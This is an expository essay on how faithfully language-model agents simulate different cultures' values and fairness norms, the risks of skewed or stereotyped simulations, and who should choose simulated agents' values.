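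Agents with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of being unfaithful. Atif and colleagues suspect that telling an agent to persuade brings out a general way of arguing that the model learned in training, which then competes with the assigned values. If so, this matters for simulated bargaining and political debate, where designers often want agents to be persuasive.

With the demographic details removed and only the values left in the persona, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Details such as nationality and religion may trigger stereotypes that override the stated values. But this test used just 82 personas, and some of the improvement may come from including proportionally fewer people with moderate values on both scales, whom the models portrayed especially badly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated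 Value Personas* (2026) examines the related idea of building personas around values.

The share of moderates, meaning personas balanced on both scales, fell from 19.8% at the start to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. A simulated vote in such a society would lack many of the people most likely to accept a compromise. Meanwhile, the share with both traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%, a shift away from Western liberal values. The topics may be partly responsible for both changes, since a conversation about unemployment benefits naturally turns to economic security.

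### Which countries do models simulate best?

An average over many countries can hide large differences between them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) defines representational equality as similar accuracy for different populations. Under this definition, a model can give different answers for different countries, as long as it predicts each country's answers about equally well.

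The researchers used 160 questions from the World Values Survey and 2,420 groups in 59 countries, such as young women in Egypt. Instead of asking a model the same question many times, they read off the probability it assigned to each possible answer. This gives a predicted distribution, which they compared with the group's real one:

accuracy = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions

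The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. In its common form, it reaches 1 when they have no answers in common. After averaging over questions and groups to get one accuracy for each country, they calculated

unevenness = standard deviation of the countries' accuracies ÷ mean accuracy

Across nine open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, mean accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739. These scores measure how closely a model's predicted shares of answers match the survey's, not the percentage of answers it gets right. For example, over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine, predicted around 40% for both. If we treat the question as a choice between "completely" and any other answer, this prediction scores about 0.97 for the United States and about 0.72 for Iraq, so a model can score 0.72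 while missing a near-unanimous view.

Unevenness ranged from 0.0286 for ChatGLM3-6B to 0.0546 for Qwen2.5-72B. The most even model isn't necessarily the best choice for a badly served country. ChatGLM3-6B ranks first on Jian and colleagues' combined score for accuracy and evenness, but its mean accuracy, calculated from that score, is only about 0.68. A country two standard deviations below the mean would score about 0.64 with ChatGLM3-6B and 0.67 with the less even GLM-4-9B. A modeller who cares most about the worst-served population should compare each model's lowest accuracy, as the maximin rule requires.

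Most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, wider internet use and better-rated governments. They did well on North America, Australia and Europe, and badly on Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Richer countries had the same advantage in the repeat of the Global Preference Survey, which used different questions and mostly different models, so the pattern doesn't depend on one survey.

When GLM-4-9B simulated Iraqis, its errors also tended toward American answers. On more than half of the questions, its prediction was closer to Americans' actual answers than to Iraqis'. Jian and colleagues chose these two countries because they contrast strongly, so the effect may be weaker for other pairs.

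### Which remedies helped

Jian and colleagues also tried four ways to improve the simulations:

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Effect on evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish where people speak it | Usually better, worse for some models | Better or stable for four models, worse for four |
| Adding the group's real answers to three related questions | Better for nearly every model | Better for nearly every model |
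| Further training on text in the local language | Better on average for all six languages tested | Gains differed between countries |
| Further training on preferred answers | Mostly no better | Mostly no better, sometimes worse |

Adding real answers worked best. When a simple keyword search selected the related questions, the unevenness of GLM-4-9B fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. The benefit was smaller in some cases when the models first rewrote the search in their own words, perhaps because their assumptions affected the search.

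This remedy, however, needs a survey of the same group. It could help a researcher who knows how Jordanians answered most of a questionnaire and wants to estimate the rest, but not one studying a group that nobody has surveyed, where simulation would be most valuable. For fairness norms, the closest equivalent would be to tell the model how a population divides money when luck determines earnings, then ask how it would divide money when merit does. Even that could fail, because a population's choices in the first case can be a poor guide to its choices in the second, as with Canada and India.

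### Is it enough to prompt in the local language?

In one case, changing the language of the prompt reversed the model's answer. In the World Values Survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security when made to choose between freedom and security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% when asked in English to answer as a Jordanian, but gave security a probability of 79.2% when asked in Arabic.

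The example suggests that a model can hold information about a society that an English prompt doesn't bring out, but it's a selected example. Prompting in Arabic made the Llama 3 models less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries, and prompting in Spanish made a small Qwen model less accurate for Spanish-speaking ones. For four of the eight models, the improvement favoured certain language groups so strongly that a new gap between countries replaced the old one.

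In the repeat of the Global Preference Survey, GPT-4o mini answered in both the local languages and English. It reproduced 14 of 18 findings about individuals in the local languages and 12 in English. For countries, it reproduced only 1 of 35 findings in the local languages and 7 in English. A programming error, fixed before the English run, made the program discard answers of 0 on some questions in the local-language run and ask again. The results therefore don't prove that English is better, but they give no support to the idea that using the local language is sufficient.

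Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, looked at bargaining itself. They had four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic play a version of the ultimatum game with several rounds of negotiation over 100 units. The agents bargained in English, Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, with 360 games planned for each language:

| Language | Average first offer | Games ending in acceptance |
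|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

Agents bargaining in Punjabi opened with significantly lower offers than all the others, and agents reached agreement significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. Writing the language instruction in the local script produced the same broad pattern. Translating a simulation can therefore unintentionally change how its agents bargain.

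Sinha and colleagues compare the agents only with one another, so it's unclear whether the change makes them more like Punjabi speakers. The lower offers could reflect something about bargaining in Punjab, or the models' weaker command of Punjabi. The comparison with English is also uneven, because the other agents were told "You speak and bargain only in [language]", while the English agents received no language instruction. Being told to bargain may itself have made the agents tougher, though it can't explain why Punjabi differed from Hindi.

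Even a fluent model would face two further problems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests synthetic respondents in Lithuanian, points out that scores from two languages aren't directly comparable unless the questions measure the same thing in both. If the Punjabi word used for "fair" in a prompt is closer in meaning to "customary", two agents with the same norm could give different answers in Punjabi and English. The language of a prompt also doesn't identify which country's norms a model should use, since Arabic is spoken in both Morocco and Iraq, and Spanish in Spain and most of Latin America. For the Hadza, there may be too little written text in their own language for a model to learn from.

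### Why the simulations are skewed

The most common explanation is the training data. Models learn from text in which some societies appear far more often than others, and much of the text about poorer societies comes from outside them. The best direct evidence is Jian and colleagues' experiment with further training, because it changed only the training text. Adding Arabic text improved accuracy for Arabic-speaking countries by about 1.6% on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 3.4% for Morocco to a loss of 1.2% for Jordan. More text therefore helps on average, but only slightly, and text in a country's language may still come from another country.

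In the repeat of the Global Preference Survey, a country's income and digital infrastructure predicted accuracy, but its population and number of internet users did not. This suggests that the amount of text also isn't the full explanation, although the number of users is only a rough guide to how much a country writes, and an even rougher one to how much of that writing ends up in the training data. People in rich countries may also be easier to predict from the few details in a persona.

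Preference tuning is another possible cause. In this stage of training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters reward polite and generous answers, the model may be worse at simulating someone who keeps 85% of the money, as many Machiguenga did. When Jian and colleagues gave five models additional preference tuning, accuracy mostly didn't improve, and it was usually higher with human raters' preferences than with GPT's. These results are consistent with tuning being part of the problem, but they don't show that it created the gap between rich and poor countries, and the changes weren't systematic enough to suggest that it's the main cause.

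A third explanation is that models tend to answer as an average person would. If a model has to give one answer for a 40-year-old man in Botswana, the most typical answer is a good choice, but if it does this for every such man, their answers will all be the same. This would explain the lack of variety in the altruism scores.

Language models are pulled towards two different averages, which cause opposite errors. The pull towards a country's typical person makes simulated people too similar, while the pull towards the best-documented society can make them too different from one another. For example, GLM-4-9B predicted that fewer than half of Iraqis trust their family completely, although nearly all of them do. Making the model's answers more random might restore some of the missing variety in altruism, but it would make the Iraqi prediction worse.

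The pull towards an average also does not explain the debates, in which moderate agents became rare. A single survey question may encourage the typical response, while asking an agent to argue about its values encourages it to take a side. A persona that passes a survey test may therefore still behave wrongly in a negotiation, and one that fails the test may behave correctly.

None of these studies tests norms about luck and merit, but the 6-dollar spectator experiment would make a good test. A researcher could create personas for Norway, Canada, India and China, give each persona only one of the situations, and compare the results with the real spectators' choices. The model would have to match how much inequality each population leaves, how much the cause of the inequality matters to that population, and how many people hold each view. The country rankings have been public since 2020, so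 the researcher would also have to rule out that the model was just repeating them, ideally by including a country that the original study left out and surveying people there afterwards.

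## What are the risks of building in one culture's norms?

A simulation with the wrong fairness norms causes harm only if someone relies on its results to make a decision that leaves people worse off. Researchers have often observed the early steps of this process. No study appears to have traced a fairness norm from a simulation to real-world damage, so the risks that critics describe are all partly conjecture.

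### Forecasting the wrong vote

Suppose a government is considering a tax on windfalls, such as the profit a landowner makes when a new railway raises the price of a field. Its modellers use agents based on a Western survey, in which 20% of people would let someone keep a gain that came from luck. In the simulation, the tax passes by 80 to 20. If 55% of the country's real voters would let the lucky keep their gains, the tax fails in the real vote, and the government lacks the money it had planned to spend. The percentages are invented, but societies do differ over luck, as Norwegians and Indians did in the 60-country spectator experiment.

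*The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation* (Shults, Wildman and Dignum, 2018) describes a model of a smoking ban that shows how strongly a forecast can depend on the assumed norms. The agents visit a café. Some care most about the law, some about what the people around them do, and some about their own private standards. Halfway through 200 rounds, a law bans smoking. If more than half of the agents put the law first, the society responds well, because non-smokers can count on clean air. If most agents follow the crowd and smokers were in the majority before the ban, smoking continues and the café typically loses customers, as both the non-smokers and the law-abiding leave. A modeller who assumed the first society while advising the second would get the effect of the ban backwards. The model is very simple, though, and doesn't show that anyone has made this mistake.

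Some forecasts from simulated agents have been wrong when researchers compared them with real people's decisions. In Tsvetkova and colleagues' study, agents voted for much higher taxes than human participants did, and none of the six simulated citizens' panels on the Shin-Kori reactors matched the real panel's final opinion. Both were research exercises rather than advice to a government.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of an Imperial College London model used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The British government quickly acted on its projections, and the model also influenced other countries. The paper reports that later analysis suggested the model may have been suitable only for illustration. The case doesn't involve fairness norms, and one can dispute whether the resulting policies were mistakes, but it makes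 it plausible that governments would act on a simulation that isn't suited to guiding policy.

The objection is much weaker against the many models that make no forecast. Skyrms's cake players don't have to resemble Indians or Norwegians, because the model only shows what would happen if people bargained in a certain way. Even a wrong simulation can help people who know the real situation. Zhao and colleagues describe a university's emergency-preparedness team that distrusted the predictions of its evacuation simulations but found the errors useful, because they reminded the planners of things like wheelchair ramps. But modellers who simulate a distant society may not know enough about it to notice what is missing.

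Modellers can also misuse this defence. Zhao and colleagues cite Eckhart Arnold, who complains that modellers call a model merely heuristic once critics have examined it, without saying where its usefulness ends. Arnold mainly criticises simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod made famous. Axelrod suggested that advice to the players might also help national leaders. Arnold says that more than thirty years of this work produced practically no successful applications.

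A borrowed norm also does less damage when people elsewhere share it. On average, spectators across the 60 countries accepted much more inequality from performance than from luck. Modelers can therefore assume fairly safely in most places that the cause of inequality matters, but not how much it matters. The cause made the least difference in India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's population.

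### Moral choices that look like technical settings

Before a computer can simulate a fair policy, someone has to turn fairness into variables. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues, in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, work through an example in which a city's water utility wants to promote social justice. They take their definition, the protection of people who are at a disadvantage, from research on the values of public servants. They then interpret it as two goals and attach policy instruments and indicators to each. These are some of them:

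| Goal | Instruments | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution of wealth | Cheaper water for vulnerable households; higher tariffs for large and industrial users | Utility costs as a share of household income; share of households with poor home water systems |
| Equal opportunities | Scholarships for training in the water sector; digital meters that report unusually low use | Share of people without basic access; share of households using under 100 litres per person a day |

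Suppose one household earns 600 euros a month and another earns 3,000. Each pays 30 euros for the same amount of water, which is 5% of the first household's income and 1% of the second's. If the utility charges them 18 and 42 euros instead, the shares become 3% and 1.4%, and the first indicator in the table shows an improvement for the poorer household. A resident who thinks that equal use should mean an equal price would call the new charges less fair. A meritocrat would want to know why the first household is poor, but none of these indicators records the reason.

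The risk is that disagreement over what the model should measure never comes up. A policy-maker who sees a column headed "utility costs, % of income" may ask which tariff lowers the number without asking whether it is the right number to lower. Perello-Moragues and colleagues warn that such models can become black boxes, discourage people from considering other ways to frame a problem, and at worst allow decision-makers to abdicate their responsibility. They recommend stating the values openly, along with the steps from each value to its indicators.

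They acknowledge that their own method also contains a moral choice, since it defines each value by its observable consequences. If a community shares water by taking turns and cares about the turns themselves, its norm still counts only if it changes an indicator.

All of this is argument rather than observation. The water case illustrates a method, and Perello-Moragues and colleagues don't report that any utility used it or that hiding a value harmed anyone. Shults and colleagues provide something closer to an observation, because Wildman examines a finished model of extremist groups. In the model, groups tend to last when the leader is charismatic and practises what they preach, and when membership demands sacrifices. The modellers had not anticipated that this result would provide a criterion for choosing whom to assassinate. Wildman traces it partly to their simplifications. They had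 left out personal trauma and membership of several groups at once, both of which affect whether real people join or stay. They had also given each group a single leader, apparently for programming convenience, which helped make killing the leader look effective.

### Portraying a group as outsiders see it

Text rarely reveals its author's identity, so when a passage mentions blind people, for example, the writer may well be sighted. A language model trained on such text may learn what outsiders think of a group. The model is also trained to predict the most likely words, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. A modeller who asks it to simulate members of the group may then get an outsider's impression, repeated with little variation.

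Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States and four language models from 2023, including GPT-4. They covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. For each identity, they collected 100 answers per question from members of the group, 100 from outsiders imitating a member, and 100 from each model speaking as a member. They used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators', which gave 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

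| Persona | Closer to outsiders on "What is it like to be…?" | Closer to outsiders on two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model began by writing that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". In just over half of the political comparisons, portrayals of women and members of Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' imitations than to the groups' own answers. Wang and colleagues found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword it positively.

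These counts are less decisive than they look. The six measures assess the same answers, so they often rise and fall together. For many identities, the members and the imitators did not differ significantly. The high count for White people suggests that the cause is also who tends to mention an identity, not only prejudice against minorities. Wang and colleagues point out that White people rarely mention their own race.

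The evidence for flattening is stronger. On almost every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five answer categories across 100 attempts. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve the problem, because the text turned into nonsense before its meaning varied as much as that of people's answers.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and asked each model to answer as those people. With GPT-5.1, 80.8% of the simulated people were closer to the centre of their demographic group than the real person was. The figure was about 50% when the researchers replaced the simulated person with another real member of the group.

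Some of this is unavoidable, because the typical answer is a sensible guess when a model is given only someone's age, education and job. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%. Its answers moved away from the group's average, but they also matched the real person less well.

Other recent papers report similar results. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated copies of people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tests eight models, most of them small, and finds that none matches the variation among real people. In free text, the personas still reflect visible attributes such as gender and country, but not age or social class. Losing class is a particular problem when simulating redistribution, because richer people tend to accept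 more inequality.

Researchers have therefore observed the misrepresentation but inferred the harm from history. Wang and colleagues cite past studies in which researchers blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people, and caretakers who called for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. None of Wang and colleagues' own questions concerned sharing money, and all their participants lived in one country. Still, the same mechanism probably affects cultures that outsiders write about, such as the Hadza.

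### Replacing the people whose norms are at issue

A more accurate persona would make it more tempting to stop asking people. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 13 papers and three commercial products that propose or test substituting AI for human participants. Fourteen of the 16 mention speed as a reason, eight mention lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting participants from harm.

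Agnew and colleagues argue that substitution conflicts with three values, however good the models become:

- **Representation** means responding to participants' interests. A model trained on people's past writing has no way to find out that they have changed their minds or that it has misunderstood them.
- **Inclusion** means sharing power. People can refuse to take part, withhold their data, object to the study or report it. A simulated participant consents to everything, so these powers pass to the researcher or disappear.
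- **Understanding** depends on the researcher being able to imagine taking the participant's place. If an alien pressed a button in the laboratory, nobody would know whether the press expressed a preference, and a language model's answer raises a similar doubt.

Researchers who use simulated players could lose the kind of explanation that people gave in field experiments in small-scale societies. The Orma, for example, named the common-pot game after their village collections, offering an explanation no one had asked for. A simulated player might refuse a generous offer, as some Au and Gnau players did, but the researcher could not ask whether a real custom lay behind the refusal.

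The argument about power is strongest for projects that let participants help decide something, such as a welfare policy or the design of a product. Someone who answers one question in a global poll can refuse or hang up but has little other influence, so replacing that person with a synthetic participant takes less away. How often this replacement happens is also unclear. Companies sell synthetic participants, but neither Agnew and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues identify a community that lost its say as a result.

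Defenders of simulation can reply that for groups nobody studies, the alternative may be no research at all. Wang and colleagues accept that simulated respondents may have a place in pilot studies, or when a study would otherwise cost too much or distress the participants. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a fairly clear idea of how useful such a pilot would be. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, they count a model as worth 20 respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a random sample of 20 people. They tested 16 models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents. On three programmes that cover populations with less presence online, including surveys of Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17.

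If 60% of a population would reject an offer, a random sample of 15 people typically misses that figure by about 13 percentage points. That is accurate enough to expose a badly designed question, but not to show which side has the majority. Copying another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate, on average, as sampling 10 people, so the model is only modestly better than a very crude method. Asking several models doesn't help much either. All 16 together were as accurate as a sample of 25, and when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

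Simulation works much better as an addition to real data. In American polls, the best model's estimates for a demographic or political group were as accurate as polling 27 members of that group. When Bang and colleagues included the poll's overall result in the prompt, the estimates were as accurate as polling 163 members. But this requires a survey of the wider population, which rarely studied groups lack. For them, a simulated pilot can help prepare the fieldwork. It can't replace even a small field study, since a few dozen real players would provide better estimates and could explain their choices.

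### Fixing the norms of one period

A language model learns from text written before a certain date. If attitudes change afterwards, its agents may keep expressing the old ones. Agnew and colleagues call this value lock-in. In their example, a model trained before 2018 would not predict how social media users' concerns about privacy changed after March of that year. A simulated electorate could likewise vote on a wealth tax based on opinions from several years ago.

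The evidence so far doesn't suggest that this happens quickly. Bang and colleagues tested their models on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these polls, more than on the older surveys. The comparison is imperfect because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do best. A gap of a few months is also too short to show much about changes that take a generation. Agnew and colleagues regard lock-in, unlike the loss of inclusion, as a practical obstacle that better models might overcome.

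Formulas can lock in norms too. Tsvetkova and colleagues' simulated voters, for example, still have the inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt estimated in 1999. But with a formula, researchers can easily find out when a number was estimated and replace it.

In a more worrying version, the simulation influences the norms it is supposed to describe. If people consult language models about what is fair, and later models learn from what those people write, an early bias could reinforce itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that this feedback loop, combined with too much trust in the AI, can reduce the diversity of people's beliefs. In real chatbot conversations, it finds some loss of diversity in the concepts people discuss around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support. These data cover concepts in general,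 so lock-in of fairness norms remains a hypothesis.

### Turning countries into stereotypes

To avoid imposing one culture's norms on everyone, a modeller may give each country its own. This creates the opposite risk, because the simplest way to do it is to treat each country as having a single culture. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026), a study of how language models attribute emotions, used prompts that begin "You are a person from Zambia". The model then has to fill in everything else about that person from its associations with Zambia.

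Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured what happens to the differences between countries. They simulated 300 respondents per country with four language models, using questions about values in six countries and about personality in three. They then calculated how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, and compared the result with the same figure for real people:

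| What the prompt describes | Divergence between countries, compared with real people |
|---|---|
| Only the country of birth and residence | 184–501% |
| A short persona, placed in the country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| Detailed demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

When the models were given only a country, they exaggerated the differences between countries. The percentages make the exaggeration look larger than it is, since increasing the real differences by half already raises the measure to between 231% and 254%. A score of 500% therefore means that the simulated countries differ roughly twice as much as the real ones. Detailed personas shrank the differences, in some cases almost to nothing, partly because Chae and colleagues drew the details from the same list for every country, so Kenyans and Germans received the same mix of beliefs. *How Well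 Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also finds that models often give very similar answers for demographic groups that differ substantially in reality.

The usual accuracy scores can hide the loss of cultural differences. The detailed personas lost most of these differences, yet they came closest to the real answers, by a standard measure of distance, in six of eight combinations of model and survey. This was possible because the differences are small compared with the models' other errors. In the values survey, giving every country the same average answers would add an error only about 9% as large as the models' typical error. A modeller who chose the method with the best accuracy score would therefore often choose one that makes countries look alike. Even a score of 100% on the new measure wouldn't guarantee a faithful simulation, because it records the size of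 the differences but not their direction, so India and the United States could swap places without changing the score.

Rule-based agents can also encode stereotypes. The smoking-ban researchers considered linking their agents' norms to Geert Hofstede's national culture scores, which rate countries on dimensions such as individualism. The existing data were insufficient to verify the link, and Dignum warns against using descriptions of whole societies as instructions for individual agents. For example, most disagreement about fair pay is between people in the same country.

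Prompting by identity can also make differences between groups seem natural and fixed. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's post as a Black woman, its replies included "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while as a White man it wrote "Hey buddy". They found that randomly chosen personas, with details such as a pet or a favourite meal, produced at least as much variety, so a researcher who only wants varied answers doesn't need identity prompts. Random personas are less useful for simulating a particular society's norms, because the modeller needs the variety found in that society.

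## Who should choose the values of simulated agents, and on what grounds?

A modeller who worries about imposing one culture's norms or stereotyping other cultures may hope to leave values out and work only with data. Whether this is possible depends on the model's purpose.

### Can modellers avoid the choice?

David (2023), in *Implementations, interpretative malleability, value-ladenness and the moral significance of agent-based social simulations*, argues that social simulations involve value judgements even when their designers call them abstract or neutral. David borrows a test from earlier work on the ethics of algorithms, under which a program contains an "essential value judgement" if designers with different values would have rational reasons to write it differently, even with the same purpose and all else equal.

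David's main example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Tokens of two colours sit on a checkerboard, and each one moves if the share of its neighbours with its own colour is below a threshold. With a threshold of 30%, tokens end up with about 70% of their neighbours sharing their colour. Modellers usually conclude that even fairly tolerant people can produce a segregated city. But under Schelling's framing, an agent is tolerant if it doesn't insist on being in the majority, and no fact makes that the right cut-off. A designer who thinks tolerant people don't care about their neighbours' colour at all would set the threshold at zero, and no token would ever move.

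David argues that a threshold is a contentious way to represent tolerance, because it leaves out injustice and discrimination. A landlord who is happy to live among people of another colour but refuses to rent to them would count as perfectly tolerant. David applies this objection even to a model that only ranks agents, so that someone who wants a third of their neighbours to be similar counts as more tolerant than someone who wants half. Calling inequity aversion "fairness" is contentious in the same way, since a libertarian might call the same formula envy.

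The argument is weaker when a model is used only for prediction. Suppose the modeller calls the threshold "parameter C" and wants to forecast which streets will become segregated. Designers who disagree about tolerance would still have reason to choose the same value of C, the one that best matches where people move. David explicitly sets questions of accuracy aside, so this objection goes unanswered.

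A modeller who only wants to predict can avoid deciding which norms are right, but must still decide what to predict and whose errors matter most. Suppose one model misses the support for a tax by 2 points among a 90% majority and by 20 points among a 10% minority, while another misses by 5 points in both groups. The first has the lower average error, 3.8 points instead of 5, but it is much worse for the minority. Choosing between them depends on how much weight the minority's errors should get, which the data can't determine. Inferring what people want from their behaviour also requires assumptions about how rational they are, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020).

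David asks modellers to explain the values at stake and publish their code, and *The Ethics of Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Anzola, Barbrook-Johnson and Gilbert, 2022) offers a draft code of ethics for the field. Disclosure lets others see the choice, but it doesn't show that the modeller was entitled to make it. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes first-order choices about which values to use and how to define and measure them from second-order choices about who has the authority to decide this, and through what process. In a talk the same year, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh said that developers of "pluralistic" AI seem to make some first-order choices almost at random and seldom justify them in their papers.

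Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write mainly about AI systems that serve real people, so objections to imposing values are weaker for a simulation that only researchers use.

### Copying what people believe

The simplest reason to give agents a norm is that the people they represent hold it. If the agents stand for Tanzanian farmers, the modeller's own view of fairness seems irrelevant. Correcting the farmers' norms would make the model inaccurate and could hide the injustice it should reveal, because a simulation in which nobody discriminates can't show the harm discrimination does. Gabriel adds that following a community's moral beliefs is also practical, because shared values help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable.

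But injustice can shape people's beliefs. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less than others do. Some preferences are also malicious, and others concern how strangers should live their private lives.

Suppose the women in a town accept 60% of men's pay as fair because nobody has ever paid them more. Agents that simulate these women faithfully will accept it too. If a researcher then ranks wage policies by how fair the agents find their pay, equal pay will appear to bring the women no benefit. The model represents the women's beliefs correctly, but the researcher is wrong to treat those beliefs as a measure of what is good for them.

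A modeller who aims for fidelity also has to decide which beliefs to copy, because people in the same country disagree. People don't always act on what they think is fair, so the modeller has to choose whether an agent copies what they say or what they do.

### Does disagreement make every norm equally valid?

The variety of norms doesn't prove that each society's norms are right for that society, though some people would use that claim to defend copying local norms. People used to disagree about whether the Earth moves, and their disagreement didn't make both sides right. Norwegians and Indians disagree about whether a lottery winner should keep all the money, but one group could be right, both could be partly right, or there could be no right answer.

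A better argument for relativism is that evidence eventually settled the dispute about the Earth, but centuries of debate haven't settled how people should share, and the best explanation may be that there is nothing to discover. This is a serious philosophical position, but it assumes that if there were moral facts, people would have agreed about them by now, which no survey of fairness norms can establish.

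Relativism also wouldn't oblige a modeller to respect every society's norms, because that obligation is itself a norm that some societies reject. Gabriel thinks only a naive relativist could accept that whoever happens to govern a territory may decide how AI is used there, however oppressive the local practices.

Value pluralism is different from relativism, though the two are easy to confuse. *Value Kaleidoscope*, which introduces a large dataset of human values, rights and duties, describes pluralism as the view that several correct values can conflict. For example, honesty and friendship conflict when someone considers lying to protect a friend's feelings. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) gives a similar definition but adds that pluralism recognises values as culturally relative, which is a separate claim. A pluralist can believe that honesty and friendship both matter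 in every society, and that slavery is wrong in all of them.

### Choosing one theory

A moral theory provides grounds for criticising what a society believes. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out John Rawls's two principles of justice: everyone has the same basic liberties, and inequalities are acceptable only if they come with positions that are genuinely open to all and benefit the least advantaged most. An agent that follows these principles could object to the women's low pay even if the women did not. A theory also applies to situations that no survey has covered, and critics can examine the reasoning behind it.

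The difficulty is deciding which theory to use. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that utilitarian thinking dominates research on fairness in AI and should give way to an ethics of duty, because utilitarianism can neglect the value of the individual. In an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that in some settings AI systems must meet egalitarian standards of justice, with particular attention to the worst-off.

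In 2020, Gabriel argued against building AI on any single moral theory. Each of the main Western theories either has implications that seem clearly wrong in some situations or leaves too much undecided. People also reach different but reasonable conclusions about how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, so even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else through evidence and argument. Building a powerful technology on one theory would impose that theory on people who reasonably reject it. Weighting each theory by its probability of being true doesn't solve the problem, because people would disagree about the probabilities.

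Rawls therefore proposed a leading theory and also raised the main objection to imposing one. To resolve this, he looked for principles that people could accept without agreeing on morality as a whole.

### Keeping to what many traditions accept

Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they consider life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights promote welfare. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. An agent that follows principles supported in this way doesn't impose one group's morality on everyone else.

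However, the shared principles may settle very little. Gabriel notes that most people accept rights against being harmed, but these only rule out certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give an agent more guidance but have much less support. For fairness norms, there may be no overlap at all. In the 6-dollar spectator experiment, no division satisfies egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians at once, whether luck or performance decided who earned the money. If a modeller encoded only what all three accept, the agent could not decide how to divide the money.

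Agreement on general words can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

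When principles are vague, the people who apply them decide what they mean in practice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studies the annotators who judge which of two AI responses better follows a set of principles. When the principles conflict, annotators have to decide which one matters more, much as judges do, but with far less scrutiny. In a simulation, the language model has this discretion. If a persona includes the instruction "share fairly", the result depends on how the model interprets it, and models asked to divide goods fairly have often favoured the division with the highest total value.

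### Letting those affected decide

People who can't agree on a principle may still agree on a fair way to choose one. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should follow principles that result from fair processes. They argue that two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They also argue that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value.

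For a simulated welfare office, such a process might bring together claimants, taxpayers and staff to discuss the allocation rule and then vote on it. Someone still has to decide who counts as affected. For example, Gabriel asks whether future generations and animals should count, though neither could take part in the discussion or the vote.

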